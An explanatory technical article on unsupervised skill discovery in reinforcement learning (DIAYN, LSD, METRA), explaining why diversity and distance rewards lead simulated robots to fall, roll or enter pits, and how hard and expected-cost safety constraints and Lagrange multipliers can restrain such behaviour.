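# Hard safety constraints in unsupervised skill learning

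## How skill discovery works and why it finds hazardous behaviour

Unsupervised skill discovery is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent, usually a simulated or physical robot, learns many different behaviours without being given a task. The training program computes a reward from the agent's own experience, and this reward grows when behaviours differ from one another or carry the agent a long way. The designer supplies no reward for walking, grasping or reaching a goal. The agent can then use these behaviours in later tasks instead of starting from nothing.

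The skill-discovery reward has no term for damage. Simulated robots trained with it have learned to walk and run, but also to fall over, roll along the ground and enter pits. A designer can respond with a hard safety constraint, which requires that the agent never visit a state the designer's rule marks as unsafe, or with a weaker limit on the average amount of violation. Training programs commonly enforce the weaker limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it. Whether the penalty can restrain the agent depends on how strongly the skill-discovery reward favours violations.

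### States, actions and policies

In reinforcement learning, a state s describes the agent's situation at each time step. For a legged robot, the state might be a camera image or a list of the joint angles, the velocities and the position of the torso. The agent takes an action a, such as a set of joint torques, and the environment moves to the next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). A policy π(a|s), usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state.

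In the ordinary setting, the environment also returns a reward, a single number, after every step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Because the return includes later rewards, an agent will pass through states with no reward to reach states with high reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that follows from each state and action, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The policy learns about good and bad behaviour only through the reward. A robot rewarded only for forward speed will keep its balance only to the extent that falling slows it down.

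Skill discovery gives the policy a second input, the skill code z, so the policy becomes π(a|s,z). At the start of each episode, the training program draws z from a distribution p(z) and typically keeps it fixed until the episode ends. A skill is the behaviour that the policy produces under a particular code, so one network can produce many skills. The repertoire is the set of all of them. Codes may be discrete, such as an integer from 1 to 16, or continuous, such as a direction in the plane. A continuous code makes the repertoire infinite, so nobody can watch every skill in it.

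### Rewarding skills that are easy to tell apart

The older family of methods asks that an observer be able to guess the skill code from what the agent does. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave this idea its best-known form, an algorithm called DIAYN after the title. Its central quantity is the mutual information between states and skill codes,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

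where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at the agent and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. The difference is large when each state gives the code away.

Nobody can compute H(Z|S) exactly for a complicated robot, so DIAYN trains a discriminator, a network q(z|s) that predicts the code from the state. The agent's reward for a step is log q(z|s) − log p(z). Suppose there are 20 equally likely codes, so p(z) = 0.05. In a state where the discriminator does no better than chance, the reward is zero. Where it gives the true code a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.05, or about 2.89. The discriminator then trains on the new states and the policy trains on the new rewards, so each improves the other. DIAYN also gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly, which drives skills apart because a skill with noisy actions stays recognisable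 only if it stays far from the others. A common variant gives the discriminator a whole transition and uses log q(z|s,s') as the reward, omitting log p(z) because it is constant when all codes are equally likely. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) takes this form as its general case.

Falling over can earn a high reward, and the robot doesn't have to learn to balance first. If two codes make a robot walk at slightly different speeds, they pass through similar states, and the discriminator may give the correct code a probability of only about 0.5, for a reward of about 2.30 per step. A third code that makes the robot lie on its back produces a state that no walker visits. If the discriminator gives that code a probability of 0.95, the reward is about 2.94 per step, and a robot that goes down at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode collects it for the remaining 950 steps.

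A small theoretical result in the DIAYN paper also suggests that covering the space of behaviour includes covering its bad regions. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, on a square grid, two skills that split the cells evenly between them are an optimum of the mutual-information term, and nearly an optimum once the bonus for randomness is added. On a 4×4 grid, each skill then spends an eighth of its time in each of its eight cells. If one cell is a pit that the agent can climb out of, the objective does not change, and one of the two skills still spends an eighth of its time there.

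In experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The DIAYN paper lists "face flops" among the skills without treating them as a fault, since they do no damage in simulation. DIAYN also keeps p(z), the distribution over skill codes, uniform throughout training. The paper reports that an earlier method, which learned p(z), soon sampled only a handful of skills. Keeping p(z) uniform protects variety, but it also means that a code that produces falling gets as much practice as any other.

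### Rewarding distance

Maximising mutual information can also produce too little movement. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent can maximise it with tiny differences between states, provided the discriminator can detect them. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, DIAYN with continuous codes learned to hold various postures on the spot but not to travel. The paper's method, LSD, instead rewards larger distances between states.

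LSD trains an encoder φ that turns each state into a short vector, the state embedding φ(s). The embeddings lie in a latent space of states with the same number of dimensions as the skill code, so that a code can serve as a direction in it. The derivation starts from a mutual-information objective that asks the displacement over an episode, φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), to equal z. Expanding the squared error between the two leaves, apart from a constant, one term that rewards the displacement for pointing along z and another that penalises it for being long. LSD deletes the penalty. The remaining term splits into a sum over steps, and each step earns

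r = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

Without a constraint, the encoder could inflate this reward by scaling up its outputs. LSD therefore requires that the distance between two embeddings never exceed the distance between their states, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. It enforces this without a Lagrange multiplier by using spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's weights so that the network cannot stretch distances.

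*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept the reward and changed the measure of distance. The difference between two camera images is a poor measure of how far a robot has moved. METRA instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which depends on how the environment works and not on how states are represented. The constraint on the encoder φ becomes ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s' can directly follow s.

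For example, suppose a step moves a two-dimensional embedding from φ(s) = (2.0, 1.0) to φ(s') = (2.6, 1.3). The change is (0.6, 0.3), and its length is about 0.67, which is within the limit of 1. If the skill code is z = (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the code is z = (−0.6, 0.8), the reward for the same movement is −0.36 + 0.24 = −0.12, because that code rewards movement in a different direction. With a code of length 1, the maximum reward per step is 1, which requires moving the full permitted length in the direction of z. The limit prevents the encoder from multiplying every embedding by ten, which would raise the first reward to 6.6 for the same physical motion.

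### Why the step limit is not a safety constraint

METRA enforces its limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, and a reader who meets the phrase "constrained skill discovery" could take this for a safety mechanism. The training loop shows otherwise. The encoder φ trains to increase the average of

(φ(s') − φ(s))·z + λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖²),

where ε is here a small slack constant. The multiplier rises while embeddings move too far and falls while they stay within bounds. The policy then trains on the reward (φ(s') − φ(s))·z alone, and λ appears nowhere in its update. METRA's multiplier puts a price on how the encoder draws its map. A safety multiplier would put a price on where the policy goes. A robot tumbling down a flight of stairs can satisfy METRA's limit at every step.

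Zheng and colleagues show that METRA enforces the limit only on average, because it uses one multiplier for all pairs of neighbouring states. They trained METRA on Ant for 20 million environment steps and sampled 10,000 transitions. The mean squared movement was 0.9884, just under the permitted 1, but individual values varied widely and some exceeded the limit. This does little harm in an encoder, since METRA still works well, but it would matter a great deal if the limit were on collisions.

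Zheng and colleagues also argue that METRA is closer to mutual-information methods than it appears. In their analysis, its encoder optimises an approximate bound on mutual information, and its policy reward is such a bound without a term that discourages exploration. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features, roughly matches METRA, but it failed to discover skills on Ant when they restored that term. The exploration these methods need to discover skills also leads the agent into hazardous behaviour.

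### Speed, collisions and rolling

Under METRA, an episode's undiscounted rewards sum to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))·z. If the step limit held for every pair of states, this sum could not exceed the temporal distance between the first and last states. A robot that walks carefully and takes 200 steps to reach a spot it could have reached in 80 would earn at most 80. To earn 200, it must finish somewhere that is 200 steps away by the fastest route. The reward therefore favours moving as fast as possible, and temporal distance does not measure what the fast route does to the robot or its surroundings.

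Under LSD, the physical size of a state change matters directly. If the state includes velocities, a robot that hits a wall at speed and stops has changed its state sharply within one step, and its embedding can move by up to the same amount. Some of that gain cancels if the robot recovers, because only the first and last embeddings count in the undiscounted total, but a robot that ends the episode upside down keeps it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* describes a related method whose distance function gives larger values to transitions that are harder to achieve with the current skills. A robot that has learned to walk seldom crashes, so this function can assign a large distance to a violent crash.

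Reported skills fit this account. With 16 discrete codes on Ant, LSD learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips, and on HalfCheetah it learned to roll forwards and backwards. METRA with discrete codes produced a backflip. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that METRA's simulated quadruped moved around mainly by rolling, and lists tripping and entering pitfalls among the other undesirable results of plain skill discovery. These descriptions do not give a rate of dangerous events.

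The quadruped could learn to roll without first learning to coordinate four legs, and the reward did not penalise rolling. When Kim and colleagues used a few example videos to steer the same kind of robot towards upright running, it covered more ground than METRA's did, which suggests that a reward for distance does not simply favour dangerous behaviour. METRA's experiments also left out early termination, the common practice of ending an episode when the robot falls, because the aim was to learn without any prior knowledge. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which adds a safety constraint to skill discovery on real machines, notes that falls can damage a physical robot.

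### How a hazardous skill reaches later tasks

Skill discovery is the first of two phases. In the second, a designer supplies a task reward and trains a high-level controller, written π^h(z|s) in the METRA paper, that selects a skill code z based on the current state s. The skill policy carries out that skill for a fixed number of steps, and then the controller selects again. DIAYN's controller selected a skill every 100 steps when Ant had to visit a series of waypoints and every 10 steps when HalfCheetah had to clear hurdles. LSD and METRA freeze the skill policy during this phase and train only the controller.

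Freezing the policy saves a great deal of training, but it also carries whatever the first phase learned into every later task. If every code that moves the quadruped forward does so by rolling, then delivery, patrol and search tasks will all involve rolling. Penalising rolling in the task reward helps only if some code moves the robot another way, because the controller can choose among codes but can't change what a code does or interrupt a skill halfway through its 100 steps. The designer could unfreeze the policy, and DIAYN does fine-tune single skills for particular tasks, but they would then have to repair the fault again for each task.

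LSD and METRA can also send the agent to a goal state g without a controller, by setting z to the unit vector from φ(s) to φ(g). The formula uses only the start and the goal, not what lies between them.

Reuse can also turn a harmless skill into a hazardous one. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained METRA with the agent always starting at the same point, then moved the starting point. The same skill code produced a different path because the policy had tied its behaviour to absolute position. A controller starts each skill wherever the last one ended, so safe behaviour from the original starting point is weak evidence of safe behaviour in use. *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, which introduced safe skill discovery as a problem in its own right, therefore called for a set of skills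 "inherently safe to be composed" for later tasks.

### What newer methods have added

Work from 2025 and 2026 still builds on these objectives. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses DIAYN and METRA to learn its skill library. *COLLIE* (2026), a method for guiding skill discovery, treats distance maximisation as the outstanding approach and METRA as its formal derivation. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) adds symmetry to the same approach, so that a robot can apply what it learns in one orientation to others.

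Several additions make training more efficient. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces uniform sampling of codes with a generator trained to propose codes on which the policy is still improving. It also confines the embedding to a bounded region and rewards the agent for approaching the point z in that region, whereas METRA rewards travel in the direction z. GenDa (Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps METRA's reward but relabels old trajectories. As the encoder changes during training, a trajectory stored under one code may come to point in another direction, so GenDa relabels it with its current direction. GenDa also hides from the policy the information that φ already captures, such as absolute position, which makes a skill behave more consistently from new starting points. Neither method gives the agent a reason to avoid harm,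 and the regret-aware generator favours codes that are still improving even if the resulting behaviour is hazardous.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that discovers skills and learns its task at the same time instead of in two phases. Its skills earn reward for raising or lowering one learned feature of the observation, a reward closely related to LSD's. The part of the agent that learns from task reward can choose either a skill or a single action, and over time it turns useful stretches of skilled behaviour into a policy over single actions. The agent therefore need not keep using a bad skill. But the skills still learn only from changes in a feature, and the task reward corrects only what the designer thought to include in it.

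Researchers have mostly addressed safety by supplementing the discovery reward. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses human preferences to address the lack of constraints in skill discovery. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) observe that discovery rewards give no feedback on whether a behaviour is safe or physically feasible, and that the resulting skills tend to be "overly aggressive or unsafe". They divide a quadruped's state into parts, using METRA for position, which is unbounded, and DIAYN for orientation, which is bounded. They then add a style reward for stable posture and penalties on joint torques, joint speeds and breaches of the joint limits. Skills trained this way in simulation ran on a real robot without further training. However, the penalties are simply added to the other rewards, so a large enough gain in diversity can outweigh them.

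## Writing a hazard as a constraint

A constraint, unlike a penalty added to the discovery reward, does not let the agent trade safety for diversity. The designer sets a limit, and training searches for the policy that earns the most reward among those that stay within it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of an autonomous car, which must avoid collisions, not just incur a penalty for them. A fixed penalty can work as well as a constraint if its weight is right. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this when they trained a humanoid robot to squat, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and it was unclear how to choose it beforehand.

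### From a drop to a formula

Consider a robot on a raised platform. A designer can describe the danger of the edge in three ways:

- A signed distance ℓ(s) gives the distance in metres from the robot's leading foot to the edge, positive on the platform and negative beyond it. A value of 0.3 means that the foot is 30 cm short of the edge.
- An indicator I(s) equals 1 if ℓ(s) < 0 and 0 otherwise. It marks the states in which the foot is past the edge.
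- A cost c(s,a) can depend on the action too. If u is the speed towards the edge that the action commands, in metres per second, the designer might set c(s,a) = I(s) + 0.1·max(0, u) when ℓ(s) < 0.5, and c(s,a) = 0 elsewhere.

The indicator is the easiest to check, but it has the same value at 5 metres from the edge as at 1 centimetre, so unlike the signed distance, it gives the policy no warning. The cost can penalize risky actions before any harm occurs, but it also lets a fixed amount of risky behaviour count the same as actual harm. Under the formula above, ten steps of heading for the edge at 1 metre per second add up to the same cost as one step beyond it, and an agent that receives only the total will treat the two as equal.

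Sign conventions differ between papers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses negative values for failures, as here. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe region as h(s) ≤ 0, so its h corresponds to −ℓ.

For real robots, the formulas are often simple thresholds on quantities that the robot already measures. A designer can impose several at once, and researchers placed five such limits on a two-armed robot. When Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, they required a base height of at least 0.67 metres, a sideways tilt within 0.35 radians, a forward or backward tilt within 0.5 radians, and a centre of pressure inside the area spanned by the feet. For squatting, they lowered the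 minimum height to 0.4 metres. For crawling, they instead required the base and head to stay below 0.2 metres.

They could do this because they trained a separate policy for each motion. In skill discovery, one policy produces all the skills, and nobody knows in advance what they will be. If the designer applied the walking limit to every skill code, the robot could never learn to squat or crawl. The hazard is hitting the ground hard, and a low torso is only a proxy for it. A limit on impact force or downward speed would allow more skills.

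### Four requirements of different strength

After marking the unsafe states, the designer must decide how much violation to permit. In the table, an episode runs from step 0 to step T.

| Requirement | Formula | What the robot near the drop may do |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe state ever | I(s_t) = 0 at every step, under every disturbance the designer allows for | Never step over the edge |
| Violation with probability zero | P(I(s_t) = 1 for some t) = 0 | Step over only in a set of outcomes with probability zero |
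| Bounded probability per episode | P(I(s_t) = 1 for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ | With δ = 0.01, step over in one episode in a hundred |
| Bounded expected cost | E[Σ γ^t c(s_t,a_t)] ≤ ε | Step over in any pattern whose average cost stays within ε |

The top two rows differ only in cases that seldom matter in practice. Suppose the wind pushes the robot by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the robot falls only if the push is exactly 1. A fall is possible, but its probability is zero. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats a constraint that holds with probability 1 as identical to a hard one.

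A reinforcement learning problem with a bounded expected cost is a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. This formulation is popular partly because, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected return, so a training program can estimate both in the same way and combine them with a multiplier. The method also needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, names as the main advantage of soft constraints. The survey finds that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses them.

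The discount factor can hide a violation. If γ = 0.99 and the limit ε is 0.05, a skill can walk the robot off the platform at step 300 of every episode and still meet the limit. With the indicator as the cost, the fall ends the episode and adds only 0.99^300, or about 0.049, to the discounted cost.

Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues show this by noting that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.01, the probability of a violation in an episode is at most 1%. A low probability of violation doesn't guarantee a low expected number, however. A robot that falls in one episode in a hundred and then lies in the unsafe region for 200 steps has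 a 1% probability of violation but an expected 2 unsafe steps per episode.

Mestres and colleagues calculated how much discounting weakens this guarantee. Their robot chose 50 actions a second in 10-second episodes, or 500 steps per episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula guarantees a violation probability of at most about 30%, where the undiscounted limit would guarantee 1%. They still discounted because it worked better in practice. They also tried to train directly on the probability per episode, but learning tended to stall, possibly because one yes-or-no result per episode gives the policy little to learn from. Instead they used a smoothed cost, in which safe states receive a small credit that shrinks towards zero at the boundary. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) derive bounds under which the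 per-episode limit gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than the cumulative one, so the difficulty is in training with the per-episode limit, not in the limit itself.

### Which constraints are hard

A constraint is hard if it requires that no unsafe state ever occur or, for practical purposes, that violations have probability zero. An expected-cost constraint is also hard, but only if the tolerance is exactly zero and the cost is never negative, because a sum of non-negative numbers averages zero only if every term is zero with probability 1. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to turn a requirement on every future state into a condition on one number, the discounted count of future violations. Any tolerance above zero makes the constraint soft. Brunke and colleagues place limits on expected total cost in the lowest of their three levels of safety, below limits on probability.

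Some papers use "hard" more loosely than this. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) applies the term to limits on the probability of reaching an unsafe region, which permit some failures. A constraint that must hold with certainty isn't necessarily hard either, because it can still allow unsafe steps. One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires, with probability 1, that the total cost of an episode stay within a budget. With a budget of five unsafe steps, a robot could spend five steps in the hazard in every episode.

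*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a hard constraint where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that hard-constraint methods need accurate models and tend to make the robot overcautious. It classes Lagrangian methods as soft constraints. In the platform example, a hard constraint should keep the robot from going over the edge, while a soft one would be enough to discourage it from moving slightly too fast in the middle.

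The designer must also say whether the limit applies during training. In simulation it may be enough for the finished policy to comply, but a physical robot can break at the first violation.

### Averages over skills and steps

An expected-cost constraint averages over starting states as well as over what happens in each episode. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an explanatory blog post, shows the effect with two states. An agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right. Moving earns 1 point of ordinary reward but −1 on a second score, which must average at least zero. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. For simplicity, only the first step counts. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy makes the penalised move a third of the time. If half start on the left, it can make that move every time, even though the left state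 is just as hazardous, because more episodes start on the right and offset the penalty.

Because a skill code usually stays fixed for a whole episode, it works like part of the starting state. An average over starting states is then also an average over skills. Suppose a repertoire has 20 equally likely skills. Nineteen never enter the hazard and one is always in it. The average rate of violation is

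(19 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 20 = 0.05,

or 5%. A limit of 5% across the repertoire accepts this set of skills. It would equally accept 20 skills that each spend 5% of their time in the hazard. With 200 skills and one bad one, the average falls to 0.5%, so a larger repertoire makes a completely unsafe skill harder to notice.

The average also depends on how often each skill runs. The skills may be equally likely during discovery, but a later controller picks the ones that serve its task. If it uses the bad skill half the time, the robot spends half its time in the hazard rather than the 5% measured during discovery.

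A designer can avoid this by requiring every skill to meet the limit. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* defines C(s,z) as the expected discounted cost from state s under skill code z and requires C(s,z) ≤ 0 for every skill learned, so a safe skill can't make up for an unsafe one. But C(s,z) is still an average over what may happen after s, and if safe steps can have negative cost, they may cancel out a violation within the same skill.

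A low average violation rate per step can still mean a high risk per episode. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance of completing 300 steps without a violation is 0.999^300, or about 0.74, so about 26% of 300-step episodes contain at least one. Over 1,000 steps, the figure is about 63%. To keep the risk for a 300-step episode down to 1%, the designer would need to reduce the chance per step to about one in 30,000.

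Real violations are seldom independent, since a robot that has fallen tends to stay down. If the same 0.1% of steps are unsafe on average, a 300-step episode has an average of 0.3 unsafe steps. One robot could reach this average with a single unsafe step in 30% of episodes, and another with 300 unsafe steps in one episode out of a thousand. An expected-cost constraint without discounting treats the two robots as equally safe. If the hazard is a drop, only the first violation matters, and the first robot is 300 times as dangerous.

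"At most 1% violation" is therefore an incomplete requirement. The designer has to say whether the 1% applies to each state, each episode, each skill or the whole repertoire. A usable version for the robot on the platform would require that, for every skill code and every permitted starting state, the probability of crossing the edge within 300 steps be at most 1%. A hard version would replace 1% with zero.

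### When failure is already unavoidable

So far the rule has marked only failures, the states in which the foot is past the edge. In some other states, the foot is not yet past the edge but no controller can stop it from going over. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls such states irrecoverable and gives the example of a car travelling fast on a slippery surface. It distinguishes them from unsafe states, which are the failures themselves, and from states where some controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Control theorists call this last set the viability kernel. The designer specifies only the unsafe states, and the system's dynamics determine which of the others are irrecoverable.

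*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a spaceship with five states. In state 5 it has crashed. In state 4 it hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. From states 1, 2 and 3 it can stay safe forever, although from state 3 it can't get back to 1 or 2. A rule that marks only state 5 as unsafe doesn't distinguish state 4 from state 1.

If the robot on the platform is heading straight for the edge and can't turn away in time, its state is irrecoverable when its braking distance is longer than the distance left. A robot that can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At 1 metre per second that is half a metre, so a robot 0.3 metres from the edge will go over it even if it brakes at once. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres. Distance rewards encourage higher speeds, and at higher speeds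 the robot can't stop in time from more positions on the platform.

A method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes this set in general. Nakamura and colleagues give its central equation for a system with predictable dynamics as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s') },

where s' is the state that follows action a. The maximum picks the best action available, and the minimum keeps the worst margin met along the way. V(s) is therefore the smallest distance to failure on the best possible future path. For the robot 0.3 metres from the edge, ℓ(s) is 0.3 but V(s) is −0.2. The states with V(s) < 0 include both the failures and the states from which failure is certain.

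A constraint that rules out only failures acts too late if the robot applies it one step at a time. For example, a safety filter might reject an action only when the next state would be past the edge. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and acts 20 times a second covers 5 centimetres per step, so the filter approves every action until the robot is about 5 centimetres from the edge. By then, the robot would travel almost half a metre past the edge even if it braked. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) states more generally that a controller required only to stay out of the failure set at each step may reach a state where no action satisfies the constraint.

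A requirement that covers the whole future doesn't have this gap, because a robot that must never fail must also never enter a state where failure is inevitable. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes a safe policy as one that stays in the viability kernel at all times with probability 1. But training episodes are finite. If a skill ends with the robot 0.3 metres from the edge and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, the log contains no violation, and the robot falls during the next skill. The designer should therefore constrain the state in which each skill ends if a controller will chain skills.

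How far ahead the robot must look depends on how soon an irrecoverable state leads to failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, so a perfect planner that looks that far ahead can avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones. For the robot moving at 1 metre per second, the fall comes within about a second, so at 50 actions a second the planner would have to look about 50 steps ahead.

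The braking calculation also assumes that the designer knows the dynamics. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs twice the distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) requires a safe set to hold under every disturbance the designer allows for, which makes the set smaller. The set shrinks further when the robot follows a learned skill. The viability kernel contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure, but a skill policy takes only the actions it has learned. A robot may have room to stop and still go over the edge because its current skill never brakes.

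### Hazards that resist a formula

A single distance can describe the hazard at the edge of a platform, but spilling is much harder to describe. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets. If the arm pulls up too fast on the bottom of the bag, the sweets will fall out even if the arm then slows down. The outcome depends on how the bag deforms and how its contents slide, so instead of writing a formula, they trained a classifier on observations labelled safe or unsafe. Even an optimal solution would then offer assurance only relative to the data behind the classifier and the learned model of the world.

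Awkward handling is also hard to write as a constraint because the same physical event can be acceptable or harmful depending on what follows. In a simulated task, Nakamura and colleagues allowed an arm to touch, push and tilt the objects around it as long as none toppled over. They could not forbid contact because the task required it, but a rule against toppling would still let the arm drag a cup across the table by its rim. A person watching would object to the dragging, but may not be able to say at what force or angle it becomes wrong. A designer who picks a threshold anyway will forbid some harmless skills and permit some clumsy ones.

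The list of hazards is also never complete. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to be Safe* that hand-written safety rules can't scale to messy, open-ended surroundings. Chou and colleagues call it impractical for a user to program every constraint a robot should obey, and they infer the missing constraints from demonstrations. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* uses people's preferences instead.

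If the designer overlooks a hazard, I(s) is 0 wherever it occurs, so a robot can damage its surroundings without adding to its violation count. Such gaps are more likely to matter in skill discovery, because an agent rewarded for behaving in new ways has a reason to try anything the constraint allows, such as pulling on a cable or climbing onto a shelf. An agent with a single task may never encounter the hazard.

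## Training skills under the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier

Let J(π) be the average discovery reward that a policy π earns and C(π) the average amount of violation it causes. Skill discovery under an expected-cost constraint is then the problem

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a single reward and has no way to enforce a separate constraint. The Lagrangian method builds the constraint into the reward by subtracting an adjustable penalty λ for each unit of violation.

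### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines reward and violation in one expression,

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

This can replace the constraint if λ is chosen after the policy is fixed, to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − ε is positive, and raising λ lowers L indefinitely. If the policy meets the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The policy with the highest L under this choice of λ is therefore the one with the most discovery reward among those within the limit.

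Training programs reverse the order. They fix λ first, then look for the policy that maximizes L. The term λε is then a constant, so the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, where r is the discovery reward and c the cost. Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. It is an upper bound on the best reward obtainable within the limit, because any policy within the limit has L ≥ J. The bound is tightest at the λ that minimizes d(λ).

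Finding that price is easy in principle. Each policy contributes a straight line to the graph of L against λ, and d follows the highest line at every point, so its graph is a single valley. To go downhill, the program moves λ in proportion to the excess violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − ε)),

where η is a small step size. Training alternates between the two updates. The policy trains on r − λc at the current price, and the program then measures the resulting violation and adjusts λ.

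Even with the best multiplier, the maximum penalized reward could in general exceed the best reward obtainable within the limit, and training with the multiplier would then solve a slightly different problem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the two values are equal if rewards are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The main step of the proof shows that, for any two policies and any proportion, a third policy exists whose reward and cost are both averages of theirs, weighted in that proportion. When a neural network produces the policy, the gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. They add that commonly used networks output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance, so these networks can't approximate every policy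 closely.

In theory, the policy should finish training before each change of λ. This would take too long, so most programs make one small change to the policy and then a smaller one to λ. Paternain and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. It earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step elsewhere. The bridge on the shorter route was marked unsafe, and the constraint required the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe bridge under both approaches, but the duality gap closed more slowly when λ changed after every policy step. When the researchers made the agent treat each block of cells as a single cell, the gap widened, and with the largest blocks the agent never learned a successful route.

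*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same update rule to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It uses the rule instead of a fixed penalty, whose weight the designer would have to choose by hand.

### A bold behaviour and a cautious one

Suppose a robot has only two behaviours. The bold one earns a discovery reward of 10 per episode and fails in 20% of episodes. The cautious one earns 6 and fails in 2%. The designer sets ε at 5%.

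At price λ, the bold behaviour is worth 10 − 0.20λ and the cautious one 6 − 0.02λ. The bold one wins at low prices and the cautious one at high prices. They tie when 4 = 0.18λ, or λ ≈ 22.2. Neither behaviour alone is the best solution. If the robot uses the bold one in a fraction p of episodes, its failure rate is

0.20p + 0.02(1 − p),

which equals 0.05 when p is one sixth. The average reward is then 10/6 + 6 × 5/6, or about 6.67, which is more than the 6 that the cautious behaviour earns alone. The theory of the previous pages gives the same number: at λ = 22.2, the highest value of L is also 6.67.

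The update rule produces this mixture without anyone computing it. Suppose η is 20 and λ starts at zero. The robot first behaves boldly and exceeds the limit by 15 percentage points, so λ rises by 3 per round. After eight rounds λ reaches 24, and the cautious behaviour becomes the better choice. The cautious behaviour is 3 percentage points under the limit, so λ then falls by 0.6 per round. When it reaches 22.2, just below the value at which the two behaviours tie, the robot behaves boldly for one round. This raises λ to 25.2, five cautious rounds bring it back to 22.2, and the cycle repeats.

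The constraint therefore limits the hazard but does not eliminate it. Two thirds of the remaining failures come from the bold behaviour, which the robot keeps using because the limit allows it. A fixed penalty of 30 would have eliminated the bold behaviour and reduced failures to 2%, but it would also have lowered the reward. A limit of 10% would allow the bold behaviour in 44% of episodes. The optimal λ would still be 22.2, because it depends only on the two behaviours as long as the limit is between 2% and 20%. With a limit of 1%, neither behaviour would comply, and λ would rise forever. This is why the theorem requires a policy whose failure rate is strictly below the limit.

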